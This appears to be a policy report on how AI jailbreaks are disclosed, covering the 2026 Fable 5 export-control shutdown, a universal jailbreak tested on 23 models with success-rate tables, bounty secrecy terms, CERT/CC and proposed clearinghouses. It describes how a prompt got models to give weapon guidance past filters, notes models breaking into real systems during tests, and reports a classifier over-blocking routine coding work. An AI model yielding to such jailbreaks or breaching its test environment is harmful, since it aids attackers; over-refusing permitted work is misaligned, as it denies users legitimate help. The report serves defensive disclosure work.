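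*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic". On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call arranged earlier about something else. The officials suggested telling the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, were a concern.

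Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* makes Amazon's approach sound more deliberate. In that account, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Shortly after 5 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls that required government approval before any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreign national in the US as exporting it, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Willison, who was running a script to detect when access ended, lost it at 9:59 p.m.

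The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, and the department has often used this power for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. The article calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Other developers could see what had happened to Anthropic, but they had no published standard to follow to avoid a similar order.

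### What Anthropic was told, and when

People on the two sides described Friday very differently. The Anthropic column below comes from a source who spoke to Axios. The government column combines what an official told Axios with a public statement by David Sacks, a White House adviser. Nolan (2026) reported Sacks's statement in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

| | Anthropic's side | The government's side |
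|---|---|---|
| Contact before the order | A call at 1 p.m. | Hours of talks, starting early on Friday |
| What officials asked for | Both models offline within 90 minutes | A fix, or the model's withdrawal |
| What officials explained | Only that there was a "national security threat" | That a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak |
| How Anthropic responded | It argued that the jailbreak was simple and worked on other models | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused |

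Anthropic said that evening that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It also said it had reviewed the report the officials had received. Both statements can be true if Anthropic got the written report from Amazon.

It is also uncertain how much notice Amazon gave. Herrera and Nolan wrote in Fortune that the notice was prompt, but three days earlier Kahn (2026) had reported in the same magazine that outsiders did not know when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why it had tested the model. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, Amazon was responding to officials rather than volunteering a complaint about a competitor. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but neither Fortune nor Axios mentions the Forum's channel for sharing jailbreaks.

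Anthropic had at most about three days between Amazon's notice and the order, because the public release was on Tuesday. CERT/CC normally gives software vendors 45 days before disclosing a vulnerability.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". In this view, Anthropic dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access, which would have prevented the order. A source quoted by Willison (2026) suggested that resolving the dispute might only require an "attitude fix", so that officials no longer felt dismissed.

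Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. In the post for Luta Security, Moussouris argues that people who defend software need a model that can repair flaws, explain them and test the repairs, and that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Kahn reported that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Most of this support was for the general argument, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Moussouris said Anthropic wasn't paying for the review, as Willison noted, but Anthropic did choose the reviewer.

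Kahn describes an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the White House regarded Moussouris as a political opponent and that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris to review the flaw might have inflamed the dispute. Consulting an independent expert is ordinary practice when two parties disagree about a flaw, so it would be a bad reason to treat Anthropic more harshly.

Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that Anthropic had offered Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 the administration had approved. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable was released. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the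 jailbreak, although Anthropic said they never raised this with the company. Officials might have asked a developer on better terms with Washington for a fix and given it some time to make one.

### How much the bypass let an attacker do

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic concluded that the technique had got Fable 5 to do only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and had not reached any of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

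These results make it hard to argue that the outputs in Amazon's report were a danger to the country, because anyone could have got them from a model the government hadn't acted against. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it had a great deal of money at stake. Some of the flaws in the tests were also already public, so weaker models may have learned about them in training, and a planted flaw may be easier to spot than a subtle one in real software. Other models' success on those examples therefore doesn't show how much further Fable 5 could have gone on difficult code with the same bypass.

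Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, while officials focused on the model behind the safeguards. They told Axios that they didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the level of Mythos. If only the safeguards separate a public product from a dangerous one, even a narrow bypass is alarming to anyone who thinks it could be widened. Anthropic replied that it had built the safety margin to contain narrow bypasses. Amazon's report didn't settle the disagreement, because the researchers had shown one such bypass but not that it led to anything worse.

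### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the first talks ended two days later without a deal. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they thought that of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the model had to come off the market while Anthropic improved them.

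Tom's Hardware pointed out that the classifier recognises the request, but Fable 5 can still find the flaws. Anthropic blocked the exploit without fixing the underlying vulnerability, as OpenAI did after the 2023 attack on ChatGPT's training data. If attempts were independent, a 99% block rate would give a user who tried 100 times about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that answers which do get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and it also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

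Anthropic acknowledged that, since the fix, the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this, and added in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that every US developer was now under pressure to block too much to avoid being the next target. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they get a weaker model whenever the classifier wrongly flags their work as an attack.

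### A common scale for severity

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners then began to draft what had been missing in June, an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, once Fable 5 was back. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
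| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public, or as good as public |

The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

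An assessor can raise the calculated level, but nobody can lower it. Reasons to raise it include that the model revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, that the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one, or that no fix is likely soon. The rule is sensible when companies grade their own products, since they have an obvious motive to rate a jailbreak too low. But it gives less protection than it seems to, because the same company can still choose low scores on the four axes.

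The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing.

By this reasoning, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials who feared what the bypass might give access to would have scored it higher for capability gain, so using the scale might not have ended the argument. But both sides would at least have known which score they disagreed about, and a few days of joint testing might have settled it.

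Comparing a jailbroken model with other tools available at the time can understate how much it helps attackers when the same attack works on several models. If one attack unlocks five companies' models at once, each company could point to the other four and say its own model gave attackers nothing new. The companies would need to compare the jailbroken model with what attackers could do before the attack existed.

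A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the discoverability axis, so an embargo lowers its severity rating. The lower rating has some justification because fewer people can use an attack they don't know about. But an embargo is meant to allow a fix before the secret gets out. If developers use the rating to decide what to fix first, they could fix a less powerful public jailbreak before a secret one, whose rating would then jump on the day it leaked. The floor rule doesn't prevent this because the floor already includes the zero.

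An assessor could use discretion to correct the rating. Many-shot jailbreaking, for instance, would probably have qualified for a higher level because it exploited an ability that developers couldn't quickly change. It would be more reliable to give any jailbreak under embargo two ratings, one for its present state and one for if it leaked tomorrow, and to use the second to decide how quickly to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework of November 2026 also scores ease of discovery, so the Forum's members will face the same choice.

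### Notice to governments

Anthropic also promised that when someone identifies a significant jailbreak, it will quickly investigate, judge its severity and notify the appropriate officials. It will share the safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them, and will give officials its threat reports before publishing them. It also agreed to take part in a government-run vulnerability clearinghouse that an executive order had set up on 2 June. The law firm Steptoe lists coordinating future launches with the government among the conditions of Fable's return.

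The promise doesn't define "significant" or set a deadline. It also doesn't mention notifying rival developers, so a developer could keep it without warning them about a jailbreak that also works on their models.

After Meltdown and Spectre, senators complained that the chipmakers had not told the US government about the flaws for months. In 2026 the government heard within two days of the model's release, and the result was hardly better. Officials need early notice to protect their own systems, but it needs to come with a technical assessment and some idea of how long a fix will take. The draft severity scale could supply part of this information.

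Telling the government also complicates a briefing among companies. Suppose Anthropic finds an attack that works on Claude and on an OpenAI model. If it tells the government and OpenAI on the same morning, the government may ask OpenAI for a fix before OpenAI has reproduced the attack. If it tells OpenAI first, it could be accused of keeping a national security matter from the government. Companies that agree to an embargo will need to decide in advance who tells the government, when, and whether that person may name the other affected developers.

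### Whether to warn a rival after Fable 5

A developer that finds a flaw in a competitor's model now knows that calling officials in Washington can get that model taken off the market in little more than a day. There is little reason to think Amazon wanted the shutdown. It makes its own AI models, but it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. A competitor with no such stake would have more to gain from a shutdown. A company that receives a warning can't easily tell whether it is sincere or hostile, so it will be more guarded when any rival calls about a flaw.

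A company that receives a warning now has a stronger reason to act on it before disputing it. This should help where developers have been slow to respond to reports. But, as Moussouris fears, it could also lead them to block whatever behaviour a report describes, even when they think it is harmless.

Whether a developer should admit a flaw in its own model depends on what officials were punishing in June. If Sacks's account is right, it was a refusal to fix the problem, so a company that reports its own jailbreak with a fix under way would have little to fear and might earn some trust. If Anthropic's account is right, officials gave it 90 minutes and no details, and punished it for the flaw alone. The safest course would then be to tell nobody until a new classifier is running. The government never published its reasons, so other companies have to guess, and cautious lawyers will assume that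 a flaw alone is enough to be punished.

The government's treatment of OpenAI didn't make the guess much easier. The government also restricted access to GPT-5.6, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, although an official told Axios in June that other companies' models were not a comparable threat. Forkast saw a "policy asymmetry" in how the government treated the two models over similar weaknesses.

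A developer that stays silent also takes a risk. If somebody else reports the same jailbreak first, the developer will have to explain both the flaw and its silence. Many companies will probably compromise by fixing their own models quietly and briefing rivals afterwards, roughly as Google did with Heartbleed.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, as Nolan reported. But so far the shutdown has made Anthropic more open, at least about cyberattacks, the one area where the government had shown that it would act. Anthropic started a programme through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and people who use it may tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this change to outside pressure, and point out that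 Anthropic's programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks remained closed.

### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

People outside the companies also feared a government response. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for breaking new models' safeguards and publishing the results, claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards soon after its release in June. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Pliny also posted the model's supposed internal instructions. Anthropic replied that the examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards.

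In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, citing fear that publishing it would lead to model bans. This kept the method from attackers, but it isn't clear whether any developer received the details. Without them, a developer can't confirm the claim, retrain a classifier or warn its rivals, and anyone who rediscovers the attack can still use it.

The severity scale would be hard to apply to such a case. Although the jailbreak is secret, an assessor would have to decide whether someone who had published a claimed bypass a month earlier counts as a "trusted reporter". A developer that accepted them as one could score the jailbreak zero for discoverability without knowing how it worked.

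Private reporting also depends on the developer responding. Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. In July, a researcher and collaborators from CERT/CC's parent institute described several ways past the company's safeguards. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, relayed the researcher's complaint that one jailbreak still worked and that Anthropic wasn't answering emails about it.

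## Outside researchers who must notify every developer

A developer that finds a cross-model attack can call people it knows at rival companies or use the Frontier Model Forum's channel. An outside researcher usually has to find a contact at each company. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, tried to do this after discovering a universal jailbreak in September 2025. Some developers appear to have fixed the weakness since then, while others kept releasing models that had it.

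### A research tool that became a jailbreak

In August 2025, Barton-Cooper was working on software to detect AI agents that secretly act against their users' wishes. The software needed realistic examples to learn from, so Barton-Cooper wrote a prompt that got models to produce them. On 9 September, Barton-Cooper began to wonder whether someone could misuse the prompt. After two or three hours of changes, it reliably made one model answer harmful requests. Within about three days, it had worked on three of the four leading models tried, without model-specific changes.

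Barton-Cooper had been planning to publish the code with the original prompt in it. Anyone could then have built a cross-model attack in a few hours, and no developer would have had any warning.

The prompt combined techniques that had all been published before, and as in FAR.AI's tests, the safeguards failed against the combination. Pliny the Liberator later published a jailbreak of an OpenAI model that used a similar idea, apparently without knowing about Barton-Cooper's.

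Barton-Cooper also removed the prompt's six parts one at a time. Without the most important part, the attack success rate on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by 98 percentage points, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 47% of the requests. Removing another part made no difference on any model. Removing a part also shortens the prompt, which may explain some of the effect. Still, a defence that recognises one feature of the attack could block it almost completely on one company's model but only about half the time on another's, so developers that share a fix would each have to test it on their own models.

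### The test on 23 models

Barton-Cooper tested a refined version of the prompt on 23 models from seven providers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai. The test included no OpenAI models. The 179 requests came from ClearHarm, a dataset covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Each model received every request on its own and then inside the jailbreak. Most models received the full set twice, once with reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering) at its lowest setting and once with it set high.

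Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT, a scoring guide for how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. Barton-Cooper counted only a perfect score as a success. An automated grader can mistake a confident answer for a correct one, so an expert biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read some of the Gemini and Grok answers. The biologist found that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the models had still given extensive, usable detail on especially dangerous subjects.

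About 1% of the successes were borderline cases, such as refusals that included some harmful information. The rates also come from a single run of the 179 requests, so differences of a few points mean little.

The closed models' attack success rates varied widely:

| Model | Developer | Lowest reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 0% | 0% |
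| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | 83.8% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 71.5% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| Grok 4 | SpaceXAI | Not tested | 11.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | SpaceXAI | 17.3% | 30.2% |
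| Grok 4.1 Fast | SpaceXAI | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 0% | 0.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 0.6% | 0% |

The lowest success rates are the least certain. Muse Spark's 0.6% comes from a single answer that was probably misgraded, and the five successes behind Gemini 3.5 Flash's 2.8% were also doubtful. Most of the open-weight models resisted the attack poorly, though the newest ones did better.

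Across both reasoning settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78% of the cyberattack requests and 20% of the others, a weakness in its safeguards that the overall rates don't show. A developer that tested a fix only on questions about weapons could miss this kind of problem.

Some of the difference between companies probably comes from safety classifiers. Barton-Cooper counted how often a model's interface returned nothing, which suggests that a filter intervened. With reasoning set high, Muse Spark returned nothing for all 179 jailbreak attempts. SpaceXAI's filters stopped 30% to 41% of the harmful requests sent without the jailbreak but none of those sent with it, so the attack got past the filters as well as the model's training. The count can miss some filters because a company may replace a blocked answer with a short refusal.

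### Which developers responded

Barton-Cooper began contacting the affected developers in September 2025, using official channels where they existed and informal ones where they didn't. In October, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, at the address listed in the company's bounty rules for reports about its models. The email contained screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the only response was automated.

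xAI may have acted on the report anyway. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak when Barton-Cooper first tried it between September and November 2025, but in the later test the attack worked only 11% of the time. The parts of the Grok models' reasoning that users could see often mentioned a new warning flag for biological risk just before a refusal. The company hasn't confirmed that it fixed this particular jailbreak, and a general improvement in its safeguards would look the same from outside. Without a reply, a researcher can't tell whether a company has fixed the problem, or when it would be safe to publish.

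Anthropic's newer models resisted the attack completely, probably because of better training and classifiers. There is no public evidence that the report played any part. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash after Barton-Cooper started notifying developers, and all three were vulnerable to some degree, though each less than the one before. Barton-Cooper shared the prompt with the affected developers that could be reached but hasn't published a list of them, so Google may never have received it.

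Barton-Cooper published the results in 2026, at least ten months after finding the attack, and left out the prompt. AI safety institutes and affected developers can ask for a fuller private report. Even a limited account has risks, because attackers can use a list of vulnerable models to choose targets. Barton-Cooper decided that the public and people working on defences should know the results, and that the techniques were already known.

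In 2023, the model-stealing researchers gave OpenAI and Google the standard 90 days' notice, and both companies acted around the deadline. Barton-Cooper's disclosure had no common deadline, which may have made it easier for companies to put off a fix.

Better connections help only a little. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, and he knows people at many of the companies. In his experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own schedule for fixing it, and don't guarantee they will do anything.

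### How a secrecy agreement can block a second report

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement for the programme's predecessor, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Participants in Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks need the company's express consent to discuss a jailbreak outside the programme, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

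Suppose a researcher joins OpenAI's programme, finds a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6, and then discovers it also works on Gemini. A useful warning to Google would have to include the prompt, which the programme's agreement covers. The researcher can ask OpenAI for permission, but OpenAI may refuse or take months to answer. OpenAI could also warn Google itself through the Frontier Model Forum, but the researcher can't force it to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous. This ambiguity is enough to deter most people, because someone working alone is unlikely to risk a lawsuit to resolve it.

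Companies have a good reason to forbid early publication, since a researcher who posts a working jailbreak before the fix is ready could help someone cause serious harm. A private warning to another affected developer doesn't create the same danger, and it protects people the first company can't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep prompts and harmful answers confidential, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would also exempt reports to governments and to other affected developers. Such exemptions are rare, probably because they give the company less control over who learns of its weakness.

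Strict agreements also deter some of the people companies most want to hear from. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, users of the forum Hacker News objected that it silenced participants and left everyone outside the programme with no responsible way to report. One user who was interested in the work thought signing was "a lot to ask". A skilled tester who refuses to sign may keep quiet or post the attack publicly. Anthropic has also warned that a malicious researcher without a well-paid, legitimate channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

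### What Anthropic's programmes allow

OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to researchers who accept secrecy. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing, but it requires no secrecy agreement and leaves researchers free to warn other developers. They can also publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. A programme could easily pay researchers and still let them warn other developers.

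Anthropic's rules for ordinary security flaws are harder to follow. In terms posted in May 2026 on HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws in other organisations' services. But in the same section, it asks them not to tell any third party about a flaw, or even that it exists, until it gives written permission. A researcher could perhaps comply by showing OpenAI that an attack works on ChatGPT without mentioning Claude. OpenAI would then not learn that the attack also works on another developer's model, which it would need to know before agreeing on a publication date.

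The terms also let Anthropic share a submitted report with third parties when fixing the flaw requires it. Anthropic can therefore brief its rivals immediately, while the researcher may have to wait for permission.

An older policy that Anthropic (2026) closed the same month was clearer. In it, Anthropic asked anyone whose finding affected several AI services to send each organisation a separate report. The new terms no longer include this request but still allow such reports. Neither policy formally covers jailbreaks, which Anthropic tells people to email to a separate address, and neither specifies whether people who do so may tell other companies.

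### Google's case against a jailbreak bounty

Google pays for reports of many flaws in its AI products, but not for jailbreaks. SecurityWeek quoted the company as saying, "We don't believe a Vulnerability Reward Program is the right format" for problems with a model's content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's view that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work.

Barton-Cooper's results partly support both sides. The attack worked less well on each new generation of Gemini, as one would expect if robust fixes need long research. But Grok 4 also became more resistant, apparently without SpaceXAI having to replace the model, so a developer can probably do something useful sooner.

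Google's argument is also mainly about paying rewards. Google can read and answer reports without paying for them, and it encourages people to report harmful answers through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two ways of doing this. One is a thumbs-down button that lets users label an answer unsafe, but Google doesn't acknowledge the report. The other is a legal complaint form, where Google warns that it may take no action. Neither has a place to describe the method behind an answer, so a user can flag one set of weapon instructions but can't explain that the same prompt would produce many more, or that it also works on Claude.

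### One notice, four announcements

Companies that learn of a problem together may still disclose it separately. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case involving Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models' instructions called it a simulation.

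Irregular told the four developers at about the same time, in late July, but they had no common publication date. They announced the incidents separately over seven weeks, with Google last, in September. For much of that time, the incidents looked to the public like a series of unrelated breakouts. If the shared problem had been a jailbreak, the first announcement could have exposed the other three companies' users.

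### CERT/CC's attempt in 2025

A neutral coordinator can set a common date, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has already done so for jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two attacks, each reported by a different researcher, that worked with almost the same wording on many companies' products. The first affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the second affected seven of those eight.

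CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, for Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days, slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45, while Meta had 38 and X only 17. Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but no entry shows when CERT/CC told Microsoft.

CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services to stop the attacks. But its entries for individual vendors contain only one statement, from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC listed the other six companies as having sent no statement. They may have fixed the problem quietly, but users can't tell which of them did.

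This was still far easier for the two researchers than what Barton-Cooper went through later that year, because CERT/CC found and notified the companies for them. It also told DeepSeek on the same day as the leading American developers, which wouldn't happen through the Frontier Model Forum's channel. But CERT/CC couldn't make the companies answer, and it judged each jailbreak to be of low severity on its own. It is hard to know whether developers would respond better to a more dangerous one.

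### FLARE-AI and the Vultron protocol

Many AI researchers don't know that they can go to CERT/CC. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had seven questions, and the longest, from the American research nonprofit MITRE, had 53. Eight of the systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but the team found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Only CERT/CC's form and one of Google's asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, which a company needs to know before it can plan an embargo.

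The team's answer is FLARE-AI, a free, open-source tool that came out in July 2026. The researcher first answers three questions:

- whether the flaw has already caused harm
- whether someone could use it maliciously
- whether it involves child sexual abuse material, in which case the tool directs the person to the proper authorities

The tool then shows only the questions that apply. Six are required, and a detailed report can have up to about 30 answers. The tool puts the report into a standard format that software can read, suggests recipients, and sends it to those the researcher chooses, without keeping a copy. Recipients can include AI developers, public incident databases and CERT/CC.

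FLARE-AI would have saved Barton-Cooper a lot of searching and form-filling, but it can't make recipients reply. Some of its reports go to companies' official email addresses, and Barton-Cooper had already used xAI's. The tool also doesn't grade the flaw, set a publication date or check whether a company has fixed it. A researcher who wants that would have to add CERT/CC as a recipient and hope it takes the case. Longpre and colleagues have tried the tool with security researchers but don't yet know whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

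The experts consulted included staff from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but none from SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are also outside the Frontier Model Forum, so a researcher would need the most help reaching them.

CERT/CC's Vultron protocol covers what happens after everyone has received the report. It is a set of rules for cases with many participants. It separately tracks how each participant is handling the report, whether there is an embargo, and what has happened to the flaw, including whether each vendor has a fix and whether the public or attackers know about it. Any participant can propose an embargo or a new end date, and the others can accept, refuse or suggest another. The embargo should end if the flaw becomes public or attacks begin.

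Rules like these would have given the companies in Irregular's case a way to agree on a date. They would be harder to apply to a jailbreak, because Vultron assumes a vendor either has a fix or doesn't, while a fix for a jailbreak may only lower its success rate from 95% to 15%. The participants would need to agree on a test in advance, for example that the attack must succeed on fewer than 1% of a fixed set of requests, and repeat it when a developer releases a new model. Otherwise, they might close a case after Google protects one version of Gemini and miss the same weakness in the next.

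### A clearinghouse and who would pay for it

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a paper in which 34 researchers proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass standard reports to everyone affected. They worried that people who find flaws often tell only one developer, or nobody. FLARE-AI carries out the delivery part of that plan. The 34 researchers also offered legal wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith researchers, because someone who fears a lawsuit may not report a flaw.

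Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse with a broader role. It would take reports all year, grade them on a common scale and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. Developers would have a limited embargo period in which to make fixes, and the clearinghouse would help them share defences. Afterwards it would pay the researcher a reward and help them publish. It would also release statistics on how often each model was jailbroken and how long fixes took.

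Under one proposal, the participating developers would fund the rewards. Sharing the cost makes sense, because a single report can help several companies. If five developers split a $50,000 reward equally, each would pay $10,000 to learn of an attack on its own model. But a company that objected to a high severity grade, or to statistics showing that it was slow, could threaten to stop paying. Fixed contributions agreed several years ahead would weaken that threat.

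Some developers will refuse to contribute, and the clearinghouse would have to decide whether to warn them anyway. Warning everyone seems right, since the purpose is to protect the public, and leaving some developers unwarned exposes their users and gives attackers models to target. Contributors may then wonder why they are paying, so the clearinghouse could offer them other benefits, such as help with testing their fixes.

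Public money would avoid some of these problems. The US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsors CERT/CC, for example. But a Chinese developer might not trust a coordinator that depends on the American government. After the Fable 5 shutdown, American developers might also worry about what officials would do with early notice of a jailbreak. Combining public money with fixed industry contributions would make the clearinghouse less dependent on either.

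### Who would be let in

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak and have them accept limited secrecy terms. This would help keep out criminals looking for information or rewards, but it would also keep out people who work under pseudonyms, as Pliny does, some of whom find serious attacks and are willing to publish them. It might be better to accept reports from anyone, but check identities before paying a reward or sharing anything confidential. Staff would lose some time to false reports, but real attacks that the clearinghouse would otherwise turn away may end up on social media.

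The clearinghouse would also need to check developers, because they would receive working attacks. It could require a company to show that it runs an affected model and has staff who can fix it. Otherwise, anyone could set up a small AI company to collect jailbreaks that work on larger companies' models.

A company that qualifies might still misuse a warning about its own model by trying the attack on competitors' models. The clearinghouse can't fully prevent this, because a developer needs to see the attack to fix the vulnerability. It could at least avoid telling recipients which other models are vulnerable, though a recipient could find out by testing them.

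### The danger of storing working attacks

Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place would attract attackers, which is why FLARE-AI keeps no copies. The risk is greater for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. An attacker who steals a description of a software bug may need considerable skill to exploit it, but can use a stolen prompt immediately. A cross-model attack would also work on several companies' products.

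Many copies of such attacks already exist in researchers' files, company inboxes, bounty platforms and the Frontier Model Forum members' shared repositories. A clearinghouse would add another collection, probably the most complete one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to host shared datasets for training classifiers, which would make it even more attractive to thieves.

Keeping no copies of attacks would also cause problems. The clearinghouse needs to see an attack to grade it, and someone has to keep a copy to test later models. Without a surviving copy of the prompt, Barton-Cooper could not have shown that successive versions of Gemini were still vulnerable.

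The clearinghouse could keep a permanent record of who reported each attack, whom it told and when each company said it had a fix, but hold the attack itself only while the case is open. Each developer would keep its own copy for testing new releases. A thief who broke into the clearinghouse could steal only the attacks from open cases, though these are the most valuable because some companies would not yet have fixed them. Developers would also be testing their own models, so the arrangement would work only if they agreed to report the results or let an outside tester check them.

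## Open-weight models that cannot be patched

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would give developers a limited embargo, long enough to make a fix. No embargo is long enough for an open-weight model, because the developer can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked on almost every harmful request sent to some of these models, and it will keep working on those copies.

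### Why the embargo has no natural end

A software embargo normally ends when the vendor has a fix to release. Some owners of affected systems install it late or never, as happened with Heartbleed, but most want it because the flaw exposes them to attack. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to get help with a weapon is the attacker, and won't install an update that makes the model refuse.

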